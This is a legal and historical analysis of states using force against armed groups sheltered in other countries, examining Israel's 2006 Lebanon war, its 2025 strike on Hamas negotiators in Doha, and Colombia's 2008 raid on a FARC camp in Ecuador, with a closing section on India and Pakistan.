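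In August 2002 the White House had deplored Russia's bombing of Georgia as a violation of sovereignty. It did not describe Israel's bombing of Syria that way. The cases differed in that Israel had just lost 19 people and Russia had lied about its raid. But Washington's reactions also closely matched its relations with the countries bombed, since Georgia was a friend of the United States and Syria was not.

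### Lebanon, 2006: a government that did not control the group

Hezbollah is an Iranian-backed Lebanese Shia movement with its own armed force. On the morning of 12 July 2006, it fired rockets at northern Israel. Its fighters then crossed the Blue Line, the boundary that the UN drew when Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000. They attacked an Israeli patrol, killed three soldiers and captured two. The UN's head of peacekeeping told the UN Security Council's *5489th meeting* (2006) that five more Israeli soldiers died during and after an attempt to rescue the captives.

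Israel sent the Council a letter the same day. Gillerman (2006), in *Identical letters dated 12 July 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, placed responsibility on "the Government of Lebanon, from whose territory these acts have been launched". He also blamed Iran and Syria for supporting Hezbollah. He faulted Lebanon's government for "ineptitude and inaction", which he said had left it without authority over its own territory for many years. He reserved Israel's right to act under Article 51 and relied on resolutions about Lebanon, including Resolution 1559 of 2004, which called for the country's militias to disband. Unlike in 2003, he did not cite Resolution 1373.

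In Jerusalem, Israeli leaders made a much stronger accusation. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert said the raid was not a terrorist attack but "the action of a sovereign state", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Atmosphere of war in cabinet meeting*. Minister Isaac Herzog pointed out that the Lebanese government included Hezbollah ministers and knew what kind of organization Hezbollah was. Israeli spokesman Mark Regev told reporters that Hezbollah was part of Lebanon's ruling coalition, VOA reported.

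These accusations are inconsistent, because Lebanon was an aggressor if the raid was an act of the Lebanese state, but at most a negligent host if it was too inept to govern its own south. Two days later, Gillerman made a third suggestion when he quoted an unnamed Lebanese minister as saying that Hezbollah had "taken the whole of Lebanon hostage". He even told the Lebanese ambassador that the ambassador would, deep down, rather be sitting on Israel's side. Gillerman would not have said this if he believed that the ambassador's government had just started a war.

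The evidence supports a finding that Lebanon was negligent. On the day of the raid, the Lebanese government said it had not known of the operation and did not endorse it, and Israel produced no evidence to the contrary. Under the rule in the Nicaragua case, Hezbollah's acts would count as Lebanon's only if Lebanon had effective control of the operation. The presence of Hezbollah ministers in the government did not change this. A minister represents the state in the work of his ministry, but his position does not make his party's militia part of the national army.

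Hezbollah's presence in the government made the charge of tolerance more serious, because the Security Council wanted the group disarmed. But Lebanon's fifteen-year civil war had ended only in 1990, and trying to disarm Hezbollah by force could have started another. Ghana's ambassador reminded the Council that these difficulties were well known.

### Why it matters whether Israel hit Hezbollah or the state

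Gillerman told the Council that Israel was concentrating its response "mainly on Hizbollah strongholds, positions and infrastructure". By then its forces had also bombed Beirut's international airport and two air bases, set fuel depots on fire, destroyed roads and bridges, and imposed an air and sea blockade. UN officials had reports that more than 50 civilians and one Lebanese soldier had been killed. Lebanon said in *Identical letters dated 17 July 2006 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (United Nations, 2006) that over 100 civilians had been killed within four days.

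Lebanon's weakness could at best justify attacks on Hezbollah. To justify attacks on Lebanon's airport and bridges, Israel had to show either that Hezbollah was using them or that Lebanon itself had done something that made it a lawful target.

Israel gave military reasons for some of these strikes. Its army said it had hit roads and bridges to stop Hezbollah from moving the captured soldiers. *News of the Israeli-Hezbollah confrontation* (2006), published by the Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research center, described the strikes on infrastructure as a way to hinder rocket fire. Such reasons can be valid, because an army may destroy a bridge that its enemy uses to move rockets, whoever owns the bridge, provided the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

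But according to the Jerusalem Post, the plans the Israeli cabinet approved on the first night were meant to push Hezbollah back from the border and also to put pressure on the Lebanese government to dismantle it. Bombing a country to put pressure on its government is coercion of the host state, and the host government's ineptitude cannot justify that. It was also likely to be self-defeating, since bombing the airport would not make a weak government more able to disarm a militia. Lebanon's ambassador made a similar point, saying that the attacks undermined the government just as it was trying to extend its authority over the whole country.

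Israel found more sympathy in the Council than in 2003, because Hezbollah had plainly attacked across the line that the UN had confirmed Israel had withdrawn behind. Russia condemned the capture of the soldiers, and Argentina said it did not deny Israel's right to defend itself. Both objected to the scale of the response, which Russia called disproportionate. Qatar's ambassador objected to the claim that Lebanon was responsible, saying it was "a grave development" for Israel to blame the Lebanese government for something it knew nothing about.

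The American ambassador, John Bolton, condemned Hezbollah, called on Lebanon to take control of all its territory, and did not criticize Israel's campaign. He also demanded that Syria arrest Khaled Mashal, a Hamas leader living in Damascus. He said there was no excuse for a UN member to "knowingly harbour a recognized terrorist". Mashal later moved to Qatar, where Israel tried to kill him and others in 2025.

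### Later claims against Lebanon and Syria

The war lasted 34 days and killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis. It ended with Resolution 1701, which required the Lebanese army to deploy in the south. Sofer reported in *Olmert* that the prime minister told his cabinet Hezbollah would no longer be "a state-within-a-state" and that Israel would deal with the Lebanese government instead. Hezbollah kept its weapons, so Israel was now holding responsible a government that still could not control them.

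Israel also used Lebanon's failures to answer a UN inquiry that criticized how it had fought. According to UN News' *Lebanon*, Israel's representative complained that the inquiry's report did not mention Lebanon's duties to disarm Hezbollah and prevent attacks from its territory. Lebanon did have those duties, but its failure to meet them could at most help explain why Israel went to war, and the inquiry was about whom and what Israel had hit.

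Hezbollah began firing into Israel again in October 2023, a day after Hamas attacked from Gaza. Israel killed much of Hezbollah's leadership the following year, and under a ceasefire in November 2024 Lebanon agreed to stop the group from attacking. In August 2025 the Lebanese cabinet told the army to prepare a plan to disarm Hezbollah. Israel kept up its strikes and said that the group was rebuilding. By then it was hard to describe the Lebanese government as unwilling to stop Hezbollah, so Israel's case depended on the government being unable to do so, or too slow.

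In Syria, Israel spent more than a decade bombing Iranian forces and arms bound for Hezbollah while Bashar al-Assad was in power. *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense* (Kutty, 2025) notes that Israel relied on the unwilling-or-unable test for strikes there. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, Israel destroyed much of the Syrian army's heavy weaponry, saying that extremists might seize it. This went further than the usual harboring claim, because Israel was acting against what some group might later do with the state's weapons.

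Israel said it bombed the Syrian defense ministry in July 2025 to protect the Druze, a religious minority. This was not a harboring claim, although the target was again the host state's military. Israel was still striking Syria and Lebanon that September. Algeria's ambassador told the UN Security Council's *9992nd meeting* (2025) that Israel had hit Syria, Lebanon, Yemen and Qatar in the span of days.

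### Qatar, 2025: the strike on Hamas's negotiators

On 8 September 2025, gunmen killed six people at a bus stop in Jerusalem, and Hamas claimed the attack. The next afternoon, Israeli aircraft struck a residential compound in Doha, Qatar, where Hamas's leaders abroad had reportedly gathered to discuss an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza. According to Gannon's *Unwilling, Unable, and Unavoidable*, the targets included Mashal and Khalil al-Hayya, Hamas's chief negotiator. Hamas said its senior leaders survived. The strike killed al-Hayya's son, his office manager, three other people affiliated with Hamas, and a 22-year-old Qatari security officer.

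Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended the strike in a video on 10 September, the eve of the anniversary of the 2001 attacks. He called 7 October 2023 Israel's September 11. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people that day and took 251 hostages. *Israel 'Did Exactly What America Did'* (Ghermezian, 2025) quotes him accusing Qatar of harboring terrorists, financing Hamas and giving its chiefs "sumptuous villas". He said Israel had done what America did when it went after al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and killed bin Laden in Pakistan. He told Qatar and "all nations who harbor terrorists" to expel them or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will".

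Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, made the same case to the Security Council on the anniversary itself. Israel Hayom's *Pakistan seethes, Security Council stunned as Danon eviscerates UN terror apologists* (2025) quotes him as saying that Resolution 1373 forbids any state to harbor terrorists or give them safe haven. He added that when American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan, the world asked why he had found shelter there, not why they had struck on foreign soil. The United Nations' *Israeli Strikes in Qatar Risk ‘New and Perilous Chapter’* reports that Danon also listed French operations in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso and Mauritania and British air strikes in Iraq and Syria. He asked why Israel should be singled out if those were justified.

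Most of these precedents are weaker than they seem. France operated in the four African countries with their governments' consent. Britain bombed Islamic State in Iraq at Iraq's request, though its strikes in Syria lacked the host state's consent. The United States at least made its demands before it attacked Afghanistan.

The killing of bin Laden in 2011 is the closest match, since American forces went after one man in Pakistan, a partner, without asking its permission. But bin Laden was in hiding, and the United States had never agreed to his presence and was not negotiating with him through Pakistan.

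Danon was right that Resolution 1373 forbids states to give terrorists safe haven. But like Putin in his 2002 statement, he did not explain why a breach of that duty would give another state the right to use force.

### Qatar's answer

Qatar's prime minister, Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al-Thani, spoke at the same meeting. He did not deny that Hamas leaders were living in Doha. According to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Prime Minister to UN Security Council* (2025), he said that the government had set the compound aside for negotiating delegations and that everyone involved in the mediation knew Hamas's negotiators lived there with their families. Israeli officials had also come to Qatar for the talks. He credited the mediation, which Qatar ran with Egypt and the United States, with the release of 148 hostages.

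His ministry went further and said that the United States and Israel had requested the mediation under which Qatar hosted the Hamas office. Kutty writes, more cautiously, that Qatar had openly hosted Hamas's political bureau since 2012 with the tacit consent of both governments.

Al-Thani also answered the comparison with 2001. He pointed out that the Taliban had kept a political office in Doha, which the United States used to negotiate the 2020 agreement on ending its war in Afghanistan. The United States had never attacked the Taliban's negotiators there, although it killed the movement's leader, Akhtar Mansour, with a drone in Pakistan in 2016. The Doha office is the part of the Afghan war that most resembles Israel's case.

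### Whether mediation can count as harboring

Israel has a serious argument that the armed attack that began in October 2023 had never ended, so it did not need to wait for a new one. Hamas was still fighting in Gaza and holding hostages, and it had claimed a deadly attack in Jerusalem the day before the strike. Kutty, who rejects the argument, notes that the United States reasoned in the same way about al-Qaeda after 2001. The targets were also more than diplomats. *Striking out* (Sharon, 2025) describes them as part of Hamas's chain of command, with a role in military decisions. If so, they would generally be lawful targets in the war itself.

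Unlike a weak state that has lost control of a remote area, Qatar knew which Hamas leaders it was hosting and where they lived, and it could have arrested or expelled them at any time. Israel's defenders add that nothing else was working. Nearly two years of talks had not freed all the hostages, Hamas had refused American-backed proposals, and Danon said Hamas was stalling on another that Israel had already accepted. Israel's defenders could also reasonably ask where immunity for negotiators would end. If it covered everyone in a delegation for as long as talks continued, a group could run a war from a safe capital and keep its commanders alive by never reaching an agreement.

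The first problem with this argument is that Qatar hosted the Hamas leaders openly and without defying Israel. Yuval Shany, an Israeli professor of international law, told Sharon that Israel had apparently acquiesced in their presence for the sake of negotiations. A government can change its mind about such an arrangement, but it then has to tell the host. Shany said it was "not clear" that Israel had ever given Qatar the choice between removing Hamas and facing Israeli action. The day after trying to kill the men, Netanyahu demanded that Qatar expel them or bring them to justice.

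Netanyahu also described the strike as a response to the Jerusalem shooting, which makes it look like retaliation, whereas self-defense has to stop or prevent an attack. Kutty finds no evidence that Hamas's leaders in Doha were directing imminent operations from Qatari soil, and he argues that Israel had time to ask Qatar, Washington or the Security Council to act. He applies a strict nineteenth-century standard under which the need for force must be instant and overwhelming. That standard is less decisive than he suggests, because Israel's main argument is that the attack on it was already under way. His point about time is stronger, because a state that says force is its only remedy must first try the obvious alternative, and Israel has not shown that it asked Qatar to expel the leaders.

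Kutty also relies on the law of neutrality, which makes a neutral country's territory inviolable. Mediating does not make a neutral country a party to the war. But the 1907 treaty he cites dealt with wars between states, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a war with a group like Hamas.

*The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, by Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh, argues that harboring used to mean direct operational help but is coming to include political tolerance, diplomatic engagement and mediation. Qatar was clearly able to act, so the only question was whether it was unwilling. The paper warns that governments will hesitate to host talks if doing so counts as unwillingness.

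This worry is well founded, because any mediator between a state and an armed group must let the group's representatives in, keep them safe, and decline to hand them over. An accusing state would cite those same acts as proof of safe haven. Mashal's history shows that hosting such a person does not by itself determine whether a state will be accused of harboring. In 2006 the United States described his presence in Damascus as the knowing harboring of a terrorist, but it accepted the presence of Hamas's leaders in Doha because it wanted someone to talk to them.

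A mediator's protection still has limits. If Qatar had let the Hamas leaders it hosted direct attacks from Doha, or had let them stay after the talks had ended and Israel had asked for their removal, Israel's claim would have been much stronger. Israel might then have had a case for the strike without treating the mediation itself as an offense.

### The apology and the American guarantee

CGTN (2025) reported that all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike in a joint statement that did not name Israel. France's ambassador called it unacceptable "regardless of the motivation". The American representative, Dorothy Shea, said eliminating Hamas was a worthy goal but bombing Qatar advanced neither Israel's goals nor America's. She added that President Donald Trump had assured Qatar it would not happen again.

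Washington responded more sharply than it had in 2003, even though Israel made almost the same argument and a massacre of civilians had again set off the strike. The most obvious difference was that the host state, Qatar, was mediating on America's behalf and housed the largest US military base in the region.

Arab and Muslim leaders met in Doha on 15 September to condemn the strike, and Netanyahu defended it the same day, saying that terrorists should have no haven, according to DW's *Qatar holds emergency summit as Israel defends Doha strike* (2025). By the end of the month he had apologized to Qatar in a phone call that Trump arranged. Kutty quotes him as saying that Israel had "no plan to violate" Qatari sovereignty again.

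On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order under which the United States will treat any armed attack on Qatari territory as a threat to US peace and security. It promises all lawful and appropriate measures, including military ones if necessary. An executive order is weaker than a treaty because a later president can revoke it. Still, the United States, which announced the harboring doctrine in 2001, had now offered to help defend a state that Israel, one of its closest allies, accused of harboring terrorists. Syria and Lebanon had received no such promise, and Netanyahu's assurance did not cover the other nations he had warned.

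## How evidence and warning are handled: Colombia's raid into Ecuador, 2008

Shortly after midnight on 1 March 2008, Colombia bombed a guerrilla camp just over a mile inside Ecuador. The raid killed Raúl Reyes, a leader of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), which had fought the Colombian state for more than four decades. Colombia gave Ecuador no warning, and its first account of the raid to Ecuador was untrue. Colombia's main evidence against Ecuador's government came from computers its forces seized during the raid, whereas Israel, when it accused Syria in 2003, used intelligence it said it already held.

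### The camp at Angostura

Reyes, whose real name was Luis Edgar Devia Silva, was the FARC's chief negotiator and spokesman and sat on its seven-member ruling secretariat. *War Without Borders* (Marcella 2008), a study for the US Army War College, reports that he faced 121 criminal charges in Colombia, including one over the killing of 119 people in the town of Bojayá in 2002. Colombian forces had already tried to strike him four times.

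Both countries belong to the Organization of American States (OAS), which sent a commission to inspect the camp and question both governments. Its report, *Informe de la Comisión de la OEA que visitó Ecuador y Colombia* (2008), is the best account of the raid, although the commission mostly recorded the two governments' versions without choosing between them.

Colombia said it had planned to attack a camp on its own side of the border, where it expected Reyes to spend the night. At 22:30 on 29 February, an informant reported that he was at Angostura, in the Ecuadorian jungle 1,800 meters from the border. Commanders decided to hit both camps, and Colombia bombed Angostura at 00:25. Ecuador thought this was too fast, and the bombing too accurate, for an operation that relied on an informant. MercoPress' *OAS resolution eases tension between Colombia and Ecuador* (2008) carried a competing report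 that a tracked phone call from Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had revealed Reyes's location. The difference matters because Colombia would have had more time to approach Ecuador if it had known his location for longer.

Eight Colombian aircraft dropped ten bombs. Colombia said the aircraft released them from Colombian airspace, while Ecuador's air force concluded that they had flown over Ecuador. The bombs landed in Ecuador, and Colombian troops and police then flew in by helicopter. Colombia said they fought the survivors. They took away Reyes's body, a second body they wrongly believed to be another commander's, and the computers, and left three wounded women behind. One of the women told the commission that soldiers had put her on a stretcher and said they would take her, and that she then heard them leave.

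An Ecuadorian prosecutor counted 22 bodies that afternoon. Colombia had already removed two, which brings the total to 24. Some published totals are higher, partly because searchers later found the body of someone buried at the camp who had probably died days before the bombing. A Colombian soldier also died. Marcella reports that the dead included four Mexicans, who had come from a conference of far-left groups in Quito, and one Ecuadorian, Franklin Aisalla, a locksmith who had worked with the FARC's network in Ecuador for years.

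The camp was plainly a FARC base. The commission saw dormitories, a kitchen, a classroom, generators and satellite television antennas. Ecuador's own defense minister, Wellington Sandoval, said the camp had existed for two or three months, housed 20 to 30 people, and contained 30 rifles and a machine gun. Colombia could therefore show a much clearer link to the territory it struck than Israel had at Ain es Saheb in Syria.

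### What Colombia told Ecuador, and when

Ecuador's military said that its Colombian counterparts first made contact at 6:15 a.m., almost six hours after the bombing, and reported a clash with an irregular group on Colombian territory. According to a Colombian timeline in INTERPOL's forensic report (2008), Colombian forces were seizing the computers at the camp between about 5:50 and 7:50 that morning. So they were still in Ecuador when Ecuador's military was told that the clash had been in Colombia.

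President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia called Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, about nine hours after the strike, while Correa was on his weekly radio program. The coordinates Colombia first gave were wrong, and Ecuadorian soldiers did not reach the camp until 13:00.

Colombia's defense minister, Juan Manuel Santos, later said Colombia had given no notice "because we didn't trust Ecuador." He had some reason for that distrust. Marcella cites a report in the Colombian newspaper El Tiempo that Colombia's intelligence service had alerted Ecuador to FARC activity 16 times and had once supplied the locations of 25 bases. The service said that 80 percent of its alerts to neighboring governments had brought no reply or an evasive one. Ecuador had helped at times, and the senior FARC leader Simón Trinidad was captured there in 2004. But Ecuador's army had last patrolled the Angostura area a year before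 the raid.

These alerts amount to a better demand than Israel made of Qatar in 2025, because Colombia had repeatedly told Ecuador about the problem. But they do not show that Ecuador knew about this camp. Colombia sent the last alert on 26 November 2007, and if Sandoval was right about the camp's age, the FARC built the camp after that.

Colombia had a decent reason not to warn Ecuador beforehand, because one leak would have let Reyes escape. The need for secrecy might even excuse Colombia's silence while its troops were still at the camp, but it does not excuse giving Ecuador a false account once the raid was over.

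### From hot pursuit to self-defense

Uribe's first explanation was hot pursuit. *Colombia's Incursion into Ecuador and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes a CNN report that he told Correa a FARC column had fled across the border while firing at Colombian forces, who "had to defend themselves". Correa replied that the guerrillas had been asleep and that Uribe had either lied or been deceived by his commanders.

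The evidence at the camp supports Correa. Some of the dead were in their underwear, and the wounded survivor said the explosions had woken her. Colombia soon dropped its story of a hot pursuit and described the raid to the OAS commission as a planned operation to get Reyes. Hot pursuit would have been a poor legal argument even if the story had been true. The doctrine comes from the law of the sea, where a chase must stop once the ship enters another country's territorial waters, and there is no general right to continue a chase on land into another country.

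On 2 March, the Colombian foreign ministry said that Colombia had not violated Ecuador's sovereignty and had acted in legitimate self-defense. Tatiana Waisberg quotes the communiqué in *Colombia's Use of Force in Ecuador Against a Terrorist Organization*, a briefing for the American Society of International Law. Colombia then sent Ecuador a longer message offering "its apologies for the action it was obligated to undertake in the border zone". Opinio Juris' *State Practice regarding Self-Defence against Non-State Actors*, which translates the message, calls its language highly apologetic. MercoPress (2008) reported that Colombia's ambassador at the OAS, Camilo Ospina, also denied any incursion and said that helicopters had fired from Colombian airspace. Colombia then admitted to the commission that its troops had entered Ecuador without permission.

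Self-defense fits the facts better than hot pursuit does. The FARC was attacking Colombia, and Uribe said it had made about 40 incursions from Ecuador in five years. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, asked in a comment on the first Opinio Juris post what Colombia was supposed to do if rebels crossed from Ecuador day after day, and whether it had to let them sleep in peace because they were not attacking at night. If the attacks are part of a continuing campaign, a claim of self-defense doesn't fail because the fighters were asleep.

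But this argument depends on how much of the FARC's campaign came from Ecuador, and most of its war took place inside Colombia. Marcella defends the raid as preemptive, arguing that the FARC was certain to strike again. Preemption normally means stopping an attack that is about to happen, so he uses the word too broadly. The FARC was almost certain to attack Colombia again somewhere, but this did not by itself make it necessary to bomb Ecuador that night without asking Ecuador to act.

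### The accusation against Ecuador's government

At the OAS on 4 March, within days of the raid, Ospina repeated Colombia's apology for entering Ecuador, then accused Ecuador and Venezuela of cooperating with the FARC. He gave every delegation material from the captured laptops, according to the U.S. State Department's *Colombia-Ecuador Dispute* (2008), a confidential cable that later leaked. He also cited Resolution 1373 on the duty to deny refuge to terrorists, and said he hoped the two presidents who had expelled Colombia's ambassadors would show similar courage by "expelling terrorists from their territory".

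Colombia's earlier arguments, hot pursuit and self-defense against the FARC, had not required Ecuador to be at fault. Its full harboring claim now did, and Colombia could support it with a regional text as well as Resolution 1373. Waisberg notes that after the FARC bombed a Bogotá social club in 2003, the OAS declared those who harbored the perpetrators of such attacks "equally complicit". That wording is close to the American doctrine of 2001, but like Resolution 1373, it did not authorize any state to use force.

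*The Crisis in the Andes*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, gives a sympathetic explanation of why Colombia published the files. It says that if others were going to fault Colombia for breaking international law, Colombia wanted them to see that foreign officials had dangerous relationships with the FARC. This is a fair reason to publish the files, but it also suggests that Colombia was using them to share the blame for the raid. The files cannot have been the reason for the raid, because Colombia did not have them until it was over.

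Ecuador said it had been negotiating with the FARC for the release of 12 hostages, including the Colombian politician Ingrid Betancourt and three Americans, and that the raid had wrecked advanced talks, according to Common Dreams (2008), a left-leaning US news site. As with Qatar, the meetings could be evidence of mediation or of collusion, depending on what Ecuadorian officials had offered the rebels.

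### What the captured computers could prove

On 4 March, Colombia asked INTERPOL to examine three laptops, two external hard disks and three USB drives. INTERPOL chose experts from Singapore and Australia who could not read Spanish, so that the contents would not influence them. The devices held 609.6 gigabytes of data, including 37,872 written documents.

The experts looked for changes made after the seizure. INTERPOL reported in May that nobody had created, modified or deleted any user files, such as documents or pictures, that a person makes and controls. This is strong evidence against the suspicion that Colombia planted documents on the devices after the raid.

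However, Colombia had mishandled the devices at first. Between 1 and 3 March, a member of its anti-terrorist unit opened them without first making protected copies. This left traces in thousands of files, mostly system files that a computer changes automatically when someone turns it on. Police forensic specialists took over on 3 March and followed the proper procedure.

The experts also found over 2,700 files on the hard disks with creation dates in 2009, a year that had not yet begun. They concluded that the files had been created before the raid on devices with wrongly set clocks, and advised Colombia not to rely on those dates. Their explanation is plausible, particularly because all such files on one of the disks were music, video or images, which would be odd things to forge.

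INTERPOL did not examine whether the documents were true, who had written them, or whether Colombia was interpreting them correctly. It also relied partly on Colombia to determine where the devices came from. When Ecuador suggested in June that nobody had established the computers' origin, INTERPOL (2008) answered that, after reviewing Colombian records and receiving a classified briefing, it was satisfied that they came from the camp and belonged to Reyes. The wounded survivor provided some independent support for this when she told the OAS commission that she had heard soldiers say they had found a computer.

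Marcella's chronology states that INTERPOL declared the files "authentic", which is true only in the sense that Colombia had not altered them. If a FARC commander wrote that an Ecuadorian minister had promised him help, INTERPOL's examination could show that the message was on the disk before the raid, but not that the minister had made the promise. The commander might have exaggerated his connections to impress his colleagues, or misunderstood what the minister told him. INTERPOL pointed out that the accused governments could have used this limit in their defense instead of alleging tampering.

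Colombia gave the files to OAS delegations on 4 March without waiting for INTERPOL to examine them. INTERPOL published its findings on 15 May, long after the region had responded to the raid. In 2011, Colombia's Supreme Court ruled the files inadmissible because of how the authorities had obtained them.

The best evidence against Ecuador may come from its own defense minister, Sandoval, who told the newspaper El Comercio on 30 March that "we knew that Reyes was in Ecuador frequently", as Marcella reports. Sandoval also admitted that Ecuador's military intelligence and police had failed to coordinate in following up on Aisalla. His remarks support a charge of negligence, and perhaps of tolerance, but do not show that the government had agreed to shelter the FARC.

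### Whether the OAS condemned Colombia

Ecuador's foreign minister, María Isabel Salvador, wanted the OAS to condemn Colombia. In its resolution of 5 March, *CP/RES. 930 (1632/08)* (2008), the OAS Permanent Council found that Colombia had violated Ecuador's sovereignty and reaffirmed that no state may use force on another's territory "on any grounds whatsoever", but it did not use the word "condemn". Marcella's chronology mistakenly says that the OAS condemned the incursion that day.

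Two more decisions followed that month. The Rio Group, a forum of Latin American and Caribbean governments that did not include the United States, met in Santo Domingo on 7 March. The OAS foreign ministers then met in Washington, and VOA's *Organization of American States Rejects Colombian Raid into Ecuador* reported their decision.

| Date | Who decided | Decision on the raid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | OAS Permanent Council | Found "a violation of the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Ecuador" |
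| 7 March | Rio Group presidents and ministers | "We reject this violation"; noted Colombia's apology "with satisfaction" |
| 17–18 March | OAS foreign ministers | Rejected the incursion; noted the apology and Colombia's promise not to repeat it |

Both sides got something they wanted on 5 March. The US cable describes avoiding condemnation as Colombia's "key objective", and Colombia achieved it by accepting that it had broken international law. Salvador called the result a triumph for the principle that nobody may violate a country's territory, according to CounterVortex's *Lines drawn in Andean crisis*. The finding of a violation matters more in law than the missing condemnation, because a condemnation would have expressed stronger disapproval without making the raid any more unlawful.

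The resolution's wording also weakened Colombia's accusation against Ecuador. The Council described the FARC fighters as "clandestinely encamped" on the Ecuadorian side of the border, and Colombia agreed to this text the day after accusing Ecuador of working with them. The phrase fits a hidden camp better than one Ecuador was protecting, though it does not prove that Ecuador was innocent.

### Why Colombia refused to plead self-defense

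The United States was the only country in the hemisphere to explicitly support Colombia at the OAS. It refused to join a consensus on any text condemning the raid, and it tried to soften the finding of a violation. According to the State Department cable, American diplomats urged their Colombian colleagues to cite the right of self-defense. The Colombians declined, although their foreign ministry had claimed that right three days earlier.

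They gave two reasons. Uribe had already acknowledged the incursion and apologized for it, so they had no choice. They also feared that a plea of self-defense could help the FARC gain "belligerent status", meaning recognition as a party to a war instead of a criminal gang. Chávez was campaigning for the FARC to get that status. The American delegation had privately told the Colombians that it did not think they had broken the law, but it let the text pass and stated for the record that the United States had "not reached an independent judgment on the issue".

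Washington offered Colombia, a close partner, the kind of self-defense argument it had used itself, and Colombia turned it down. Colombia willingly borrowed the language about safe havens, but claiming self-defense against the FARC was politically damaging at home in a way that it had not been for the United States with al-Qaeda.

Two days later in Santo Domingo, Uribe resumed his criticism of Ecuador. He read out emails that he said proved a secret friendship between Correa's government and the FARC, and he complained that Ecuador took no action against the group. Correa called him a liar and at one point left the room. The meeting still ended with a Colombian apology, a handshake and a stiff embrace. Uribe promised that Colombia would not repeat such an operation "under any circumstances". A government sure of its right to strike FARC camps in Ecuador would have had no reason to promise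 this.

### A limited strike or a breach without excuse

Colombia's defenders can point out that this was one of the most restrained uses of force that a state has defended with a harboring claim. Colombia hit a real base, killed a senior commander and left within hours. It did not attack Ecuador's army or infrastructure, whereas Israel had attacked Lebanon's two years before. Ecuador had received many warnings and had not cleared the area. Rafael Nieto Navia, a Colombian jurist and former president of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, argues that the raid did not violate Ecuador's sovereignty. In *La "Operación Fénix" de las Fuerzas militares colombianas no violó la soberanía*, he writes that states that want the protection of international law must comply with it.

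Ecuador's failure to police a remote jungle does not remove its right to decide who may drop bombs there. Argentina's ambassador to the OAS said his country's answer was "a categorical no" to the claim that a state could take justice into its own hands on foreign soil. The second Opinio Juris post, by a Peruvian author, cites the Rio Group declaration as clear evidence that the group's members reject the unwilling-or-unable test, a point that also bears on general international law.

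That reading goes a little too far. Both the OAS and the Rio Group repeated Article 21 of the OAS Charter, which declares territory inviolable, but Article 22 permits force in self-defense. Neither body explained how the two articles fit together, and Colombia had made the question easy to avoid by not pleading self-defense. But the governments clearly refused to excuse this raid on the grounds that the FARC had a camp in Ecuador.

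Colombia had strong evidence about the camp and the danger from the FARC, fair evidence that Ecuador had been negligent, and weak evidence that Ecuador's government was the FARC's accomplice. It could have presented the strong parts honestly from the first morning. Instead, it started with a false story and then relied on files that nobody outside Colombia had checked, which gave other governments good reason to doubt the rest of its case.

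### The break in relations and the Aisalla case

Ecuador expelled Colombia's ambassador and broke off diplomatic relations. Venezuela did the same and ordered ten battalions to the Colombian border, though Marcella writes that few arrived. In April, Correa warned the FARC that he would treat further incursions as an act of war. He also announced that Ecuador would buy a radar system and 24 Super Tucanos, a type of aircraft Colombia had used in the raid. The new equipment could help Ecuador guard the border more closely, as Colombia had long wanted, but Ecuador could also use it against Colombian aircraft.

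Colombia and Ecuador did not fully restore relations until late 2010, when Santos, who had been defense minister during the raid, was Colombia's president. Waisberg's statement that they resumed relations after Colombia's apology was premature. The two countries announced a plan to do so in June 2008, but Ecuador suspended it within weeks.

Meanwhile, Ecuador had filed a complaint with the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, alleging that Colombian forces had executed Aisalla at the camp and that Colombia had never properly investigated his death. This was only the second complaint the commission had received from one state against another, according to *IACHR to investigate Ecuador complaint against Colombia* (Welsh, 2010).

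Even in a lawful operation, soldiers may not kill people who are wounded or have surrendered, so the case did not depend on whether Colombia had a right to attack the camp. Ecuadorian police had found that some of the dead had only gunshot wounds, and Correa said that some had been shot in the back at close range. The firefight Colombia described could explain the gunshot wounds, but would less easily explain shots in the back at close range.

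The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights agreed in October 2010 to hear the case. *Report No. 96/13* (2013) records that the commission closed it three years later, after the two governments reached an agreement on development and compensation along the border and Ecuador withdrew its complaint. The commission never ruled on how Aisalla had died.

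## How accused states make the same accusation: Pakistan, Afghanistan, India and Iran

Most governments in South Asia and along Iran's eastern border can answer a harboring accusation with a matching one, unlike Ecuador, which had no rebels of its own hiding in Colombia when Colombia accused it. Pakistan accuses Iran and Afghanistan of sheltering militants who attack it, while India, Iran and Afghanistan accuse Pakistan of the same. All four have used force across a border for that reason, or say they have.

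Pakistan has the longest record as both accused and accuser. The United States killed bin Laden in a raid there and carried out drone strikes on militants in Pakistan's border areas for more than a decade. In a paper for Pakistan's Research Society of International Law, Nabeel describes the country as a victim of the unwilling-or-unable test, as used by the United States and India, but adds that Pakistan seems to have used the test "problematically" in Afghanistan. In the Security Council, Pakistan has usually sided with the host state, as it did after Israel's strikes on Syria in 2003 and Qatar in September 2025. A month later, the Taliban accused Pakistan of bombing Kabul.

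### India's strikes of 2016, 2019 and 2025

In September 2016, gunmen killed 19 Indian soldiers at an army base in Uri, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Eleven days later, Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh announced that the Indian army had carried out "surgical strikes" on "launch pads" along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. He said militants had gathered there to cross over and attack. He also reminded Pakistan of its 2004 promise not to let anyone use territory under its control for terrorism against India, and said India planned no further operations.

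Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place and said Indian fire across the Line of Control had killed two Pakistani soldiers. The denial made the crisis easier to end, because Pakistan did not have to avenge a raid it said had never happened. India claims all of Kashmir, so in its view its troops had never left Indian soil.

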